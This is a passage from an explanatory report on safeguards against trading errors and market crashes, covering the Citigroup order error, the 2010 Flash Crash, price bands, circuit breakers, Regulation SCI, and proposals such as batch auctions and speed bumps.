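| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| What Citigroup's controls blocked | $255 billion |
| What went to the selling algorithm | $189 billion |
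| What the algorithm sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

A hard block, which the trader could not override, stopped more than half of the basket. A soft block, which the trader could override by confirming the order, produced a pop-up window with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss the window without scrolling down. No hard block applied to the basket as a whole, so the remaining $189 billion went ahead, even though it was more than 3,000 times the size of the intended sale.

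The algorithm limited the damage because it was designed to sell the shares gradually over the rest of the day. It had sold less than 1 percent of them when the trader cancelled the order. That was still about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell, and the sales briefly pushed down share prices across Europe. The regulators also criticized Citigroup's live monitoring, which was slow to pass on alerts about the trades.

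For example, a single limit of $1 billion per basket would have stopped Citigroup's entire order without blocking this trader's ordinary baskets, which were worth millions. Hundreds of warnings about individual shares gave less protection than one block on the total would have, partly because people who see many warnings learn to click through them. The brokers fined by Nasdaq Texas and FINRA also let staff override soft blocks without adequate rules or review.

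### Have bad orders become rarer?

No published figures show that the pre-trade checks have worked. Showing this would require a count of the same kinds of error in the same markets before and after 2011, and nobody appears to have produced one. Fines are a poor substitute because they come years after the errors. In 2016, for example, the SEC announced a penalty against Merrill for disruptions that began in 2012. The number of fines also depends on how many investigators regulators assign to these cases.

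The number of cancelled trades is no better a measure. The exchanges narrowed their standards for cancelling trades in 2010, so the number would have fallen even if traders had made just as many mistakes. FINRA (2025) describes its annual oversight report as a summary of noteworthy findings and effective practices at firms. Examiners choose those findings because firms can learn from them, so the findings cannot show how often a fault occurs.

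The most useful figures for judging the checks are in brokers' records. Suppose one broker receives 100 seriously wrong orders a year and blocks 99, while another receives one and blocks none. Outsiders would see one accident at each, even though the first broker's checks work far better. Brokers log the orders they reject but rarely publish the logs. A raw count would also mix real errors with genuine orders that hit a tight limit, so someone would have to review a sample by hand.

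Even good records wouldn't show what would have happened without the rule. Canada served as a comparison for spreads over four months, but serious errors are too rare to compare over such a short period. US brokers all faced the same deadlines, and Europe later adopted similar requirements, so no large market stayed without such checks long enough to compare. Careful brokers already had most of the controls before the rule, and some of them would have added the rest after Knight's loss even if the SEC hadn't required them.

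## What protects the market when every firm's own checks pass?

Pre-trade checks cover one firm's orders, but a market can break down while every firm stays within its limits. On May 6, 2010, US stock indexes that had already lost over 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent in minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, explained the plunge that September in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The central event in their account was a genuine sale made up of ordinary-looking orders.

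### A sale without regard to price

Investors were nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m., waiting buy orders for S&P 500 futures, the contracts that firms raced to trade in Chicago, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned.

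The fund's algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the fund had combined manual trading with algorithms that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

An algorithm that sets its selling rate by volume alone creates a feedback loop. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. Fast firms buy them and trade them back and forth, raising volume to 50,000. The algorithm then sells 4,500, although no new buyers want to hold the contracts.

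| Time | What happened in the S&P 500 future |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's algorithm starts selling. High-frequency firms are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency firms, which have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent. |
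| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises. |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes its sale while prices are climbing. |

The pause came from a safeguard that the exchange applied to everyone. Its computer stopped matching orders when a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the price outside a set range, 6 index points for this contract. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. Trading then resumed with an auction that matched the accumulated orders at a single price. Five seconds was long enough for more buyers to arrive. Spreads soon returned to normal, but CFTC staff said the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before, according to the futures industry association FIA.

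### Buyers who stepped away

The worst prices in individual stocks came after the futures contract had begun to recover. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that a person could check what was happening. These safeguards worked as designed, but because they went off together, they removed many of the buyers.

People then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether their systems could handle the volume, and whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades. Some firms quoted wider spreads, and a significant number withdrew. Others went back to trading by hand, but with volume up almost tenfold, they could follow only some of their stocks.

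Investors' market orders kept arriving, including many stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell when a stock falls to a chosen price. They reached stub quotes, prices far from the market that a market maker posts only because it must always show a quote. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. That November, the SEC approved exchange rules that banned stub quotes.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined how high-frequency firms behaved, using records of every trade in the S&P 500 future on May 6 and the three days before it. The records included account codes for more than 15,000 traders. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders.

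Those 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days. The fund was selling almost 19 times that many, so they could have absorbed the sale only by behaving very differently. But the statistical link between price changes and the accounts' trading was the same during the plunge as before it, while the link for slower market makers changed.

High-frequency traders tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, a pattern consistent with sniping. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but the records cover only completed trades in one contract, so they don't show which quotes the firms cancelled.

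The cause remains in dispute. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the joint report, that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but that did not settle how much his orders had moved the market that afternoon.

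### Would a check on each order have caught it?

The market-access rule did not yet exist, and it has never covered futures, but we can still compare the sale with its checks. The fund was a legitimate customer, and the contract was open for trading. The average trade in this futures market that day was about five contracts, or roughly $270,000, which is too small to look like an error. The algorithm's orders were also close to the current price, because the price was falling along with them.

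An exposure limit below $4.1 billion would have stopped the sale partway. But the fund was selling futures to hedge shares it already owned, so a broker would have had good reason to allow the full sale.

This case needed a check inside the algorithm. If the fund had set the algorithm to stop selling after a 2 percent fall, it would have paused before the worst of the plunge. Pre-trade checks on single orders could not have done this, because the danger lay in how the whole sale responded to the market.

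### Price bands for single stocks

The first market-level response was a pause for individual stocks. From June 2010, trading in an S&P 500 stock stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR reported. The pause began only after the bad trade had happened. A single mistaken trade could also halt a healthy stock, which is why the exchanges and FINRA designed a replacement, according to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*.

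The replacement, the limit up-limit down (LULD) Plan, took effect in stages from April 8, 2013, eight months after Knight's accident. It prevents trades in a stock outside a price band around its average trading price over the previous five minutes. For stocks above $3, the band is 5 percent either way for the largest companies and 10 percent for most others. The 5 percent bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

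Take a large company whose average price is $25. No trade may take place below $23.75 or above $26.25.

1. Buyers withdraw, and the lowest price any seller is asking drops to $23.75.
2. The stock enters a limit state for up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares offered at $23.75, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues.
3. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading everywhere for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction.

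Stocks entered a limit state 97,195 times in 2025, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), and 10,763 of these led to pauses, or about 43 a day. So in roughly eight cases out of nine, the limit state ended within 15 seconds without a pause. Limit states and pauses both rose by more than a fifth from 2024. The committee, made up of the exchanges and FINRA, saw no need to adjust the bands. Its figures don't show how many of the pauses protected anyone and how many interrupted sensible trading.

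On August 24, 2015, US stocks opened sharply lower after falls in China, and SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Many securities reopened at poor prices and paused again. The bands were twice their usual width for the first 15 minutes of trading, and large investment firms later told the SEC that the narrowing at 9:45 had hindered the recovery. The exchanges responded by keeping each paused stock closed until its listing exchange had completed a reopening auction, and by letting the auction run longer and accept a wider range of prices when buyers and sellers were far apart.

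When the SEC made the bands permanent in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), it had evidence that they worked. Exchanges had cancelled fewer trades since the bands began. SEC economists had also found signs that extreme, short-lived volatility was lower than under the earlier pauses, though the result depended on their method.

The bands miss slow declines, because the average moves down with the price. A stock that loses 1 percent a minute stays about 3 or 4 percent below its five-minute average and never touches a 5 percent band. After 20 minutes it has lost 18 percent. Bands of this kind would have missed much of the price movement that Knight's orders caused over 45 minutes.

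Until now the bands have applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In April 2026 the SEC approved a night session on Nasdaq as part of a 23-hour trading day. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which should begin on December 6, 2026. The upper and lower bands are each 20 percent away from the closing price or from the last trade by 7:45 p.m., whichever gives more room. If a stock closes at $25 and last trades at $26, it can move between $20 and $31.20 overnight.

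Trading will not pause automatically when a stock reaches a night band, but the listing exchange may halt the stock until the next session. The early morning, when many companies publish their results, still has no bands. The exchanges left it out so that prices could respond to the news.

### Halts for the whole market

A separate safeguard stops trading in every US stock at once. The exchanges created it after the crash of October 1987 and loosened it in 1998. The SEC wanted halts only for a decline of what it called "historic proportions", the Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. After the change, the Dow Jones average had to fall about 10 percent to trigger the first halt. On May 6, 2010, it fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, so trading continued.

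The present market-wide circuit breakers measure the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent before then stops it for another 15. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. These levels would probably have stopped the whole stock market at about 2:45 p.m. on May 6, 2010, just as trading in the E-mini S&P 500 future paused for five seconds.

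The 7 percent halt went off four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On the first three days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. A halt is supposed to give buyers and sellers time to find a price, so a lower close after real bad news wasn't a failure.

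Critics of halts worry about a magnet effect, in which traders sell early because they fear being locked in. A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied the four days and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But nobody can observe how the market would have behaved without the halts, and the exchanges were assessing their own system.

### Cancelling trades afterward

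Exchanges can also undo trades. On the evening of May 6, they and FINRA agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60 percent away from the stock's price at 2:40. This removed over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities.

The cutoff was arbitrary, and nobody knew what it would be until the market had closed. If a stock stood at $40 at 2:40, someone who sold at $16.10 had to accept the price, while someone who sold at $15.90 got the shares back. The cutoff also discouraged buyers when the market most needed them. A firm that bought at $15.90 and sold a related fund to limit its risk would have had the purchase cancelled but not the sale.

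That September, the SEC approved fixed standards under which exchanges compare a disputed trade with a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before the trouble started.

| Size of the event | Minimum distance from the reference price |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 stocks, priced up to $25 | 10% |
| Fewer than 5 stocks, priced from $25 to $50 | 5% |
| Fewer than 5 stocks, priced above $50 | 3% |
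| 5 to 19 stocks | 10% |
| 20 stocks or more | 30% |

The threshold for cancelling trades rises with the number of stocks affected because a fall across many stocks is more likely to reflect real selling. The higher threshold also makes large accidents harder to undo, which helps explain why most of Knight's trades stood.

For years, the cancellation standards let exchanges cancel some trades that were inside the price bands. A trade in a $60 stock could be canceled at 4 percent from the reference price, for example. In 2019 the securities industry's trade association asked the SEC to let every trade inside the bands stand. The exchanges adopted that approach in 2022 for regular trading hours, with exceptions for cases such as a faulty band, so traders now usually know at once that a trade is final. The older standards still matter at night, and Nasdaq will apply its own cancellation rules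 in the new session, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading to 23 Hours*.

### When the exchange's own computers fail

Price bands, trading halts and exchanges also depend on computers. On May 18, 2012, Nasdaq's software stalled during Facebook's initial public offering, leaving more than 30,000 orders stuck for over two hours. Nasdaq later paid a $10 million penalty. At the time of the failure, SEC oversight of exchanges' technology depended mainly on voluntary standards dating from 1989.

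In March 2013 the SEC proposed binding rules called Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI. A worse outage on August 22 strengthened the case for them. Nasdaq ran the system that combined all venues' quotes for the stocks it listed. Another exchange's repeated attempts to reconnect overwhelmed that system with messages, and a software flaw stopped its backup from taking over. Trading in every Nasdaq-listed stock stopped on all venues for about three hours.

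The SEC adopted the regulation in November 2014. It covers exchanges, clearing agencies, FINRA, the operators of the combined data feeds and the largest alternative trading systems. They must:

- maintain systems with enough capacity, security and resilience to keep markets running, and test them;
- plan to resume trading by the next business day after a wide disruption, and to restore the most critical shared systems within two hours;
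- tell the SEC immediately about serious failures, with a written notice within 24 hours;
- review their systems every year and practice using their backups with their members.

Outages have continued. On July 8, 2015, four months before exchanges had to comply with Regulation SCI, a software problem closed the NYSE for more than three and a half hours. Investors barely suffered because they could still trade NYSE stocks on other exchanges. Having many competing venues limited the harm from the outage, though it also gave fast traders more stale quotes to snipe.

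That protection disappears when the fault is in something all the venues share. On June 3, 2024, the system that publishes price bands for NYSE-listed stocks sent out faulty bands. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to trade at about $185. The NYSE paused dozens of stocks and cancelled the Berkshire trades, and cancellation is an older, cruder safeguard than price bands.

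Regulation SCI does not cover brokers, even ones as large as Knight. In March 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to brokers with very large balance sheets or at least 10 percent of trading in certain markets, and estimated that 17 would qualify. Knight, with about 10 percent of trading in listed US stocks, would have been close to the trading threshold. The extended rule would have directly required the brokers it covered to test and review the kind of software that failed at Knight. Brokers objected to the cost and to the overlap with existing rules, including the market-access rule. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

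### How far other regulators went

The CFTC first proposed a more ambitious plan, Regulation Automated Trading, in 2015. It would have required many firms that traded futures through their own direct connections to register. Firms would also have had to test their algorithms, maintain pre-trade controls and keep their source code where CFTC or Justice Department staff could inspect it without a subpoena.

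Trading firms considered their code their most valuable secret and feared leaks. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need either a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners to see it. The compromise also raised the trading volume at which a firm would have to register. The objections continued, and the agency withdrew the whole plan in 2020.

The source-code duty would have been a poor defense against another crash like that of May 6. The fund's algorithm ran exactly as configured, and an inspector reading the code beforehand would have found no error. The case for registration was stronger, because regulators would have known which firms were trading and could have demanded their records quickly.

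Late in 2020 the CFTC adopted three short principles instead. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, run pre-trade controls on all electronic orders, and promptly report significant disruptions to the agency. This is close to what Wedbush had wanted for stocks, with the exchange checking every order. It is more workable in futures because a contract usually trades on only one exchange, which can see all the orders for it. The principles let the exchanges choose the controls, although they earn fees from the firms those controls restrict.

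The EU regulates the trading firm itself. Under MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018, a firm must tell regulators if it uses trading algorithms. A detailed technical standard sets out how it must manage them. The firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, then launch it with preset limits on its orders, its positions and the number of securities it trades. It must be able to cancel all its open orders at once, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Each year it must assess its own controls and test its systems with twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months.

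| Duty | SEC market-access rule | CFTC principles | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block orders beyond set limits | Broker | Exchange | Trading firm and exchange |
| Test algorithms before use | Not stated | Left to exchanges | Required |
| Limit an algorithm's first live trading | Not stated | Left to exchanges | Required |
| Have a kill switch | Not required | Left to exchanges | Required |
| Notify regulators of algorithmic trading | Not required | Not required | Required |
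| Keep quoting as a market maker | Not required | Not required | Required, with exceptions |

Only the first duty has an equivalent in the market-access rule. FINRA narrows the gap a little by requiring people who design trading algorithms at its member firms to pass an exam and register.

Five-second alerts and limits on first use address Knight's failures directly. On August 1 Knight's router began handling a new kind of order with no automatic limit on the positions it could build up, and the firm's main risk screen sent no alerts. MiFID II exempts routers that only choose a venue, but Knight's router also chose the number of child orders, so the rules would probably have covered it. All these duties applied in London in May 2022, yet a Citigroup trader's typing mistake there sent $1.4 billion of unwanted sales into European markets. A kill switch helps only after someone decides to use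 it, and testing an algorithm doesn't catch a wrong number typed into it.

The duty to keep quoting is the one aimed at what happened on May 6, 2010, when buyers disappeared. A firm whose algorithms act as market makers on an exchange must agree to post prices for at least half of the trading day. But the duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including disorderly trading and extreme volatility that halts most of the securities in a market segment. A market maker could therefore often leave lawfully in minutes like those. If firms were forced to stay, they would charge more on ordinary days to cover the risk, or stop making markets.

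Europe has no common price bands, and each exchange sets its own thresholds for halting trading. Amendments to MiFID II that member states had to adopt by September 2025 require exchanges to publish the principles behind those thresholds. They also let national regulators step in if an exchange fails to halt trading when prices move sharply. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, goes further than Regulation SCI in that its duties to manage and test technology cover investment firms and banks as well as exchanges.

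The UK kept its own version of the MiFID II algorithm rules after leaving the EU. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority published a review of how firms that trade their own money were applying those rules, and found that the quality of the firms' annual self-assessments varied.

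## Could the speed race itself have been slowed?

Pre-trade checks limit the damage when fast trading software goes wrong, but they leave most of the reward for speed in place. The exposure limit that took effect in November 2011 slowed some snipers, but only as a side effect. An exchange that wanted to weaken the race would have to reduce what a firm gains by arriving first. It could match orders in groups instead of one at a time, as Budish and colleagues recommend, or deliberately delay orders.

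### How a batch auction works

In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

1. During the interval, firms send, change and cancel orders that other firms can't see.
2. At the end, the exchange adds up how many shares buyers want and how many sellers offer at each price.
3. It chooses the price at which the most shares can trade, and everyone who trades gets that price.
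4. If there are too few shares for all the buyers at that price, the exchange divides them in proportion to the size of the orders. It treats sellers the same way when there are too few buyers.
5. It publishes the result and the orders left over, and the next interval begins.

Firms would cancel most stale quotes before an auction. Suppose news raises the value of a stock to $10.06 while Firm A is offering 300 shares at $10.02. Firm A can cancel at any point before the interval ends. Rivals that react 0.1 milliseconds faster gain an advantage only if the interval ends after they react but before Firm A does. With a 100-millisecond interval, this happens about once in 1,000 times.

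Even then, the rivals have to outbid one another. In this invented batch, Firm A's cancellation has just missed the deadline.

| Order | Price limit | Shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A sells (stale offer) | $10.02 or more | 300 | Sells 300 at $10.06 |
| An investor sells | $10.00 or more | 100 | Sells 100 at $10.06 |
| Firm B buys, arriving first | $10.05 or less | 400 | Gets nothing |
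| Firm C buys | $10.06 or less | 300 | Buys 240 at $10.06 |
| Firm D buys, arriving last | $10.06 or less | 200 | Buys 160 at $10.06 |

At $10.05, buyers want 900 shares and sellers offer 400. At $10.06 buyers want 500, and at $10.07 they want none. The exchange therefore sets the price at $10.06, the highest price at which all 400 shares trade, and fills 80 percent of Firm C's and Firm D's orders.

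On a continuous exchange, Firm B would have bought Firm A's 300 shares at $10.02 and made $12. In the auction it buys no shares, because two slower firms outbid it by a cent. Those firms pay what the stock is worth, so they don't profit from the news and Firm A loses nothing. If sniping is no longer profitable, market makers don't need to charge investors to cover losses from it.

The main drawback is that traders have to wait. As Aldridge points out, no trade can happen between auctions, so news that arrives just after one cannot affect the traded price until the next. The average wait is half an interval, or 50 milliseconds if auctions run ten times a second. The best interval is a compromise, because a longer one lets prices go out of date and a very short one brings back some sniping.

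Another problem is that dividing shares in proportion to order size favors larger orders. If Firm D had asked for 2,000 shares instead of 200, it would have received about 348 of the 400. *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), by Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, warns that this rule may encourage traders to send larger orders than they need. It also objects that traders would not see firm quotes before they trade. Citadel Securities earns its money in continuous markets, but both objections accurately describe how the auction works.

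### Taiwan switched the other way

No large stock market has moved from continuous trading to frequent batch auctions, but Taiwan has done the opposite. The Taiwan Stock Exchange used to hold auctions throughout the day, and it shortened the interval between them in steps from 25 seconds in 2010 to 5 seconds in 2014. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the shorter intervals improved market quality overall. On March 23, 2020, the exchange replaced the auctions with continuous trading. The main share index fell 3.7 percent that day as the pandemic drove down prices across Asia, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*.

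The pandemic makes a simple before-and-after comparison useless, so researchers compared Taiwan with its neighbors. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, matched the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks with similar Korean ones. They compared the three months ending in January 2020 with the three months beginning that May, which left out the worst of the turmoil.

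| Measure in Taiwan | Average before | Change relative to Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's cost of trading (effective spread) | 22.4 basis points | +5.1% |
| Market maker's loss to price moves within 15 seconds | 4.7 basis points | +36.4% |
| What the market maker keeps | 17.7 basis points | −10.9% |
| Trading volume | 11.6 million shares a day per stock | +5.8% |

Market makers' losses rose, as the sniping theory predicts. The rise in investors' costs is less certain, because the adjusted percentages don't fit together well. The losses rose by 36.4 percent, or about 1.7 basis points, and what market makers kept fell by 10.9 percent, or about 1.9 basis points, so the total cost should hardly have changed. In the unadjusted averages, the total cost rose by about 1.1 basis points.

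Citadel Securities used Hong Kong for comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the number of shares waiting at the five best prices on each side rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, and that prices became steadier. It estimated that investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year, which is only 0.08 to 0.2 basis points of roughly 69 trillion Taiwan dollars of trading. The estimate is also indirect, because auctions have no continuously quoted spread and Citadel Securities used the size of price changes over two minutes instead.

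Indriawan and colleagues measured spreads more directly, from the best orders left over after each auction, and their comparison avoided the start of the pandemic, so their study is the better evidence for large stocks. In the less heavily traded third of their sample, investors' costs did not change, because a fall in what market makers kept offset their larger losses. A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, which Aldridge describes, found that with continuous trading, smaller stocks' prices reflected news better and investors found those stocks easier to trade. But faster traders captured more of the benefit, and individual investors lost more in smaller stocks than they had before.

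Batches therefore seem to help most in busy stocks, where races are common, and least in quiet ones. But Taiwan's five-second interval was 50 times as long as the tenth of a second Budish and colleagues suggested. Traders there waited 2.5 seconds on average, long enough to make it hard for market makers to sell unwanted shares. The shorter interval would remove most of that difficulty while still giving market makers time to cancel their quotes, so using it elsewhere would probably do less harm than batching did in Taiwan.

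### European auctions that borrow their prices

Several European venues also hold auctions during the day, but alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew after MiFID II limited trading on "dark" venues, which don't display orders. In 2019 the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, found that 99.9 percent of the orders sent to them were tied to a price set elsewhere. About 80 percent traded at the midpoint of a continuous market's spread.

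These auctions are a poor test of the proposal. In the example above, rivals had to outbid one another for Firm A's shares, and their bids moved the price to $10.06. Traders don't compete on price this way in an auction that copies the midpoint from a continuous exchange, and the speed race can continue at the exchange that supplies the price. In 2021 the SEC approved a plan by Cboe, which runs several US exchanges, to hold periodic auctions on BYX, one of its smaller ones. Cboe planned to keep continuous trading there as well.

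### Delays that slow everyone

A speed bump is a deliberate delay between an order's arrival and its execution, and an exchange can add one without replacing the order book. IEX, a US trading venue, introduced the best-known one in 2013. The bump delays every message into and out of the exchange by 350 microseconds. The SEC approved IEX as a national exchange in June 2016.

Delaying everyone equally does not help an ordinary market maker in a race. Its cancellation and the sniper's order both take 350 microseconds longer, so whoever would have won still wins. The delay protects orders whose prices the exchange adjusts. For example, an investor might leave an order on IEX at the midpoint of the best bid and offer across all exchanges. When the price moves elsewhere, a sniper sends an order to trade at the old midpoint. IEX updates the investor's order to the new midpoint while the sniper's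 order is still delayed.

Zhu, in *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System*, measured how the whole market changed when IEX became an exchange in 2016. Trading became cheaper, prices reflected news better and sniping declined, especially in volatile stocks. But when NYSE American, a small exchange owned by the NYSE's parent company, adopted a 350-microsecond delay almost identical to IEX's in July 2017, the market did not change significantly. The delay mainly benefited that exchange's designated market makers.

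IEX improved the whole market, which is surprising because it handled only about 3 percent of US trading. Rule 611 ties the exchanges' prices together, which could have spread the effect. But the result at NYSE American suggests that the delay alone doesn't produce the benefit. IEX also had its own order types, and customers who had come to it to avoid fast traders.

### Delays that slow only some

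An exchange can also delay the orders that take quotes and let market makers cancel at once. This directly helps ordinary market makers by giving each of them a head start over the snipers. The table lists five examples from Khapko and Zoican's survey and from Zhu.

| Exchange | Date | Who waits | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX (US) | October 2013 | Everyone | 350 microseconds |
| TSX Alpha (Canada) | September 2015 | Traders taking quotes | 1–3 milliseconds, at random |
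| NYSE American (US) | July 2017 | Everyone | 350 microseconds |
| Eurex (Germany), some options | June 2019 | Traders taking quotes | 1 or 3 milliseconds |
| Cboe EDGA (US) | Refused, February 2020 | Traders taking quotes | 4 milliseconds |

Firms keep their spending on speed secret, so Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, tested both designs in a laboratory. They recruited 56 management students in Toronto and put nearly all of them in groups of three. In each round, a computer made a pricing mistake worth 100 tokens, and the first student whose order arrived won them all, unless the computer corrected the mistake first. Before each round, students received 10 or 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on making their orders faster. The researchers varied the delay across the 32 rounds.

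| Who waited | Share of tokens spent on speed, fixed delay | Share spent, random delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% | Not applicable |
| Students and computer | 75% | 71% |
| Students only | 60% | 59% |

Delaying everyone had no statistically significant effect. Delaying only the students cut spending on speed by about 20 percent, and longer delays cut it further. A short calculation shows why. The computer took an average of five seconds to correct its mistake, at random times. If students alone wait for a delay of Δ seconds, the chance that the prize is still there when the delay ends is:

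chance = e^(−Δ/5)

The prize has an 82 percent chance of surviving a one-second delay, 55 percent for three seconds and 37 percent for five. A smaller chance of winning makes speed less valuable, but the students still race for any prize that survives, so spending doesn't fall to zero.

The experiment shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. The prize was worth five to ten times as much as a student could spend, which made racing attractive even when the chance of winning was low. The delays were also about as long as the computer's reaction time. Real market makers respond in microseconds, so a delay of three milliseconds would give them far more time than they need and might discourage snipers much more than in the experiment.

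Delays of this kind can hurt investors, because a quote may vanish before they can reach it. Suppose a pension fund's broker sends orders to TSX Alpha and three other Canadian venues at the same moment. The orders trade immediately on the other three, and a fast market maker on Alpha sees those trades, guesses that another order is on its way and cancels its quote. The delay lets the market maker avoid the fund's order just as it would avoid a sniper's, even though the fund had no information to exploit.

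Studies disagree about the effects of TSX Alpha's speed bump. One found that trading became harder across the Canadian market, while another found no direct effect on spreads. The exchange changed its fees at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The SEC rejected Cboe's proposal for a speed bump on its EDGA exchange as discriminatory, and said Cboe had not given enough evidence of a benefit.

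### When rain slowed the fastest firms

Heavy rain weakens the microwave signals between Chicago and New York but does not affect fiber cables, so firms with access to the towers lose their advantage over firms that use cables during a storm. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) used these storms as a natural experiment to study what happens when the fastest firms lose their lead. Investors' effective spreads fell by 2.6 percent while the rain disrupted the links, according to Indriawan and colleagues. Market makers also lost less to price moves.

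The method is strong because rain along the route has little to do with stock prices. But the saving is small, since 2.6 percent of a two-cent spread is about a twentieth of a cent. Storms are also brief, so the study cannot show how firms would behave if the towers stayed slow for years. Andriy Shkilko co-wrote this study, the Taiwan study and the study of the market-access rule, so their agreement is a little less independent than it looks, though they use different markets and events.

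### Why exchanges kept the race

Exchanges have good commercial reasons to keep continuous trading. They sell services that help firms trade faster, including fast data feeds, and each has a monopoly on co-location with its own computers. Brolley and Zoican (2019), in *Liquid speed*, cite an estimate that US exchanges earned between $874 million and $1,024 million from co-location in 2018, about as much as they earned from trading fees. If arriving first became worthless, firms would have little reason to pay for speed.

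Exchanges have spent heavily to serve these customers. The NYSE could process 17,000 messages a second at the start of 2007, 64,000 by that August and 250,000 in 2011. Brolley and Zoican estimate that about 90 percent of the fastest equipment sits idle for 90 percent of a typical day, waiting for bursts of activity. They propose that firms rent computing power when they need it, at a price that rises during a race. That would leave less equipment idle, but the races would continue.

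Exchanges also benefit from higher trading volume because they collect a fee on trades. Volume in Taiwan rose by 5.8 percent when the exchange stopped trading in batches, and Indriawan and colleagues think sniping produced much of the increase. An exchange that moved to batches might lose some of its fees even if its investors were better off.

A single exchange that slowed trading would also have to attract traders. Market makers might offer narrower spreads there, but traders in a hurry would send their orders to a faster venue. If the slower exchange succeeded anyway, its rivals could copy it. It would then soon lose the advantage it had taken the risk to gain, and every exchange would lose the income from selling speed.

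Rule 611 made this decision harder for US exchanges. The rule protects only prices that traders can reach immediately, so the SEC had to decide in 2016 whether IEX's delayed prices qualified. It decided that they did, but the case would have been much weaker for an exchange that traded only ten times a second. The SEC's 2026 proposal to rescind the rule would remove that obstacle, but would also end the protection that IEX's prices now have.

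### IEX in court

IEX later extended its protection to ordinary posted quotes with the D-Limit order, which the SEC approved in August 2020. A D-Limit order is an order to buy or sell at a stated price, which IEX automatically changes to a safer one when its formula predicts that the market is about to move. A sniper's order is still held in the 350-microsecond delay at that point, so it usually arrives too late.

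Citadel Securities asked a federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the approval. It argued that the order type discriminated against some traders and would hurt individual investors, because the price might change before their orders arrived. The court rejected the challenge in July 2022, accepting the SEC's conclusion that the order type protected investors from a specific trading strategy without unfairly excluding anyone. The ruling showed that a narrow remedy could survive a lawsuit, but the case took almost two years.

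In 2025 IEX proposed an options exchange with a similar delay and a tool to protect market makers' quotes from snipers. Citadel Securities opposed that plan as well. The idea extends naturally to options because a single stock can have hundreds of them, and one change in the stock's price can make all their quotes stale.

### The case for leaving the race alone

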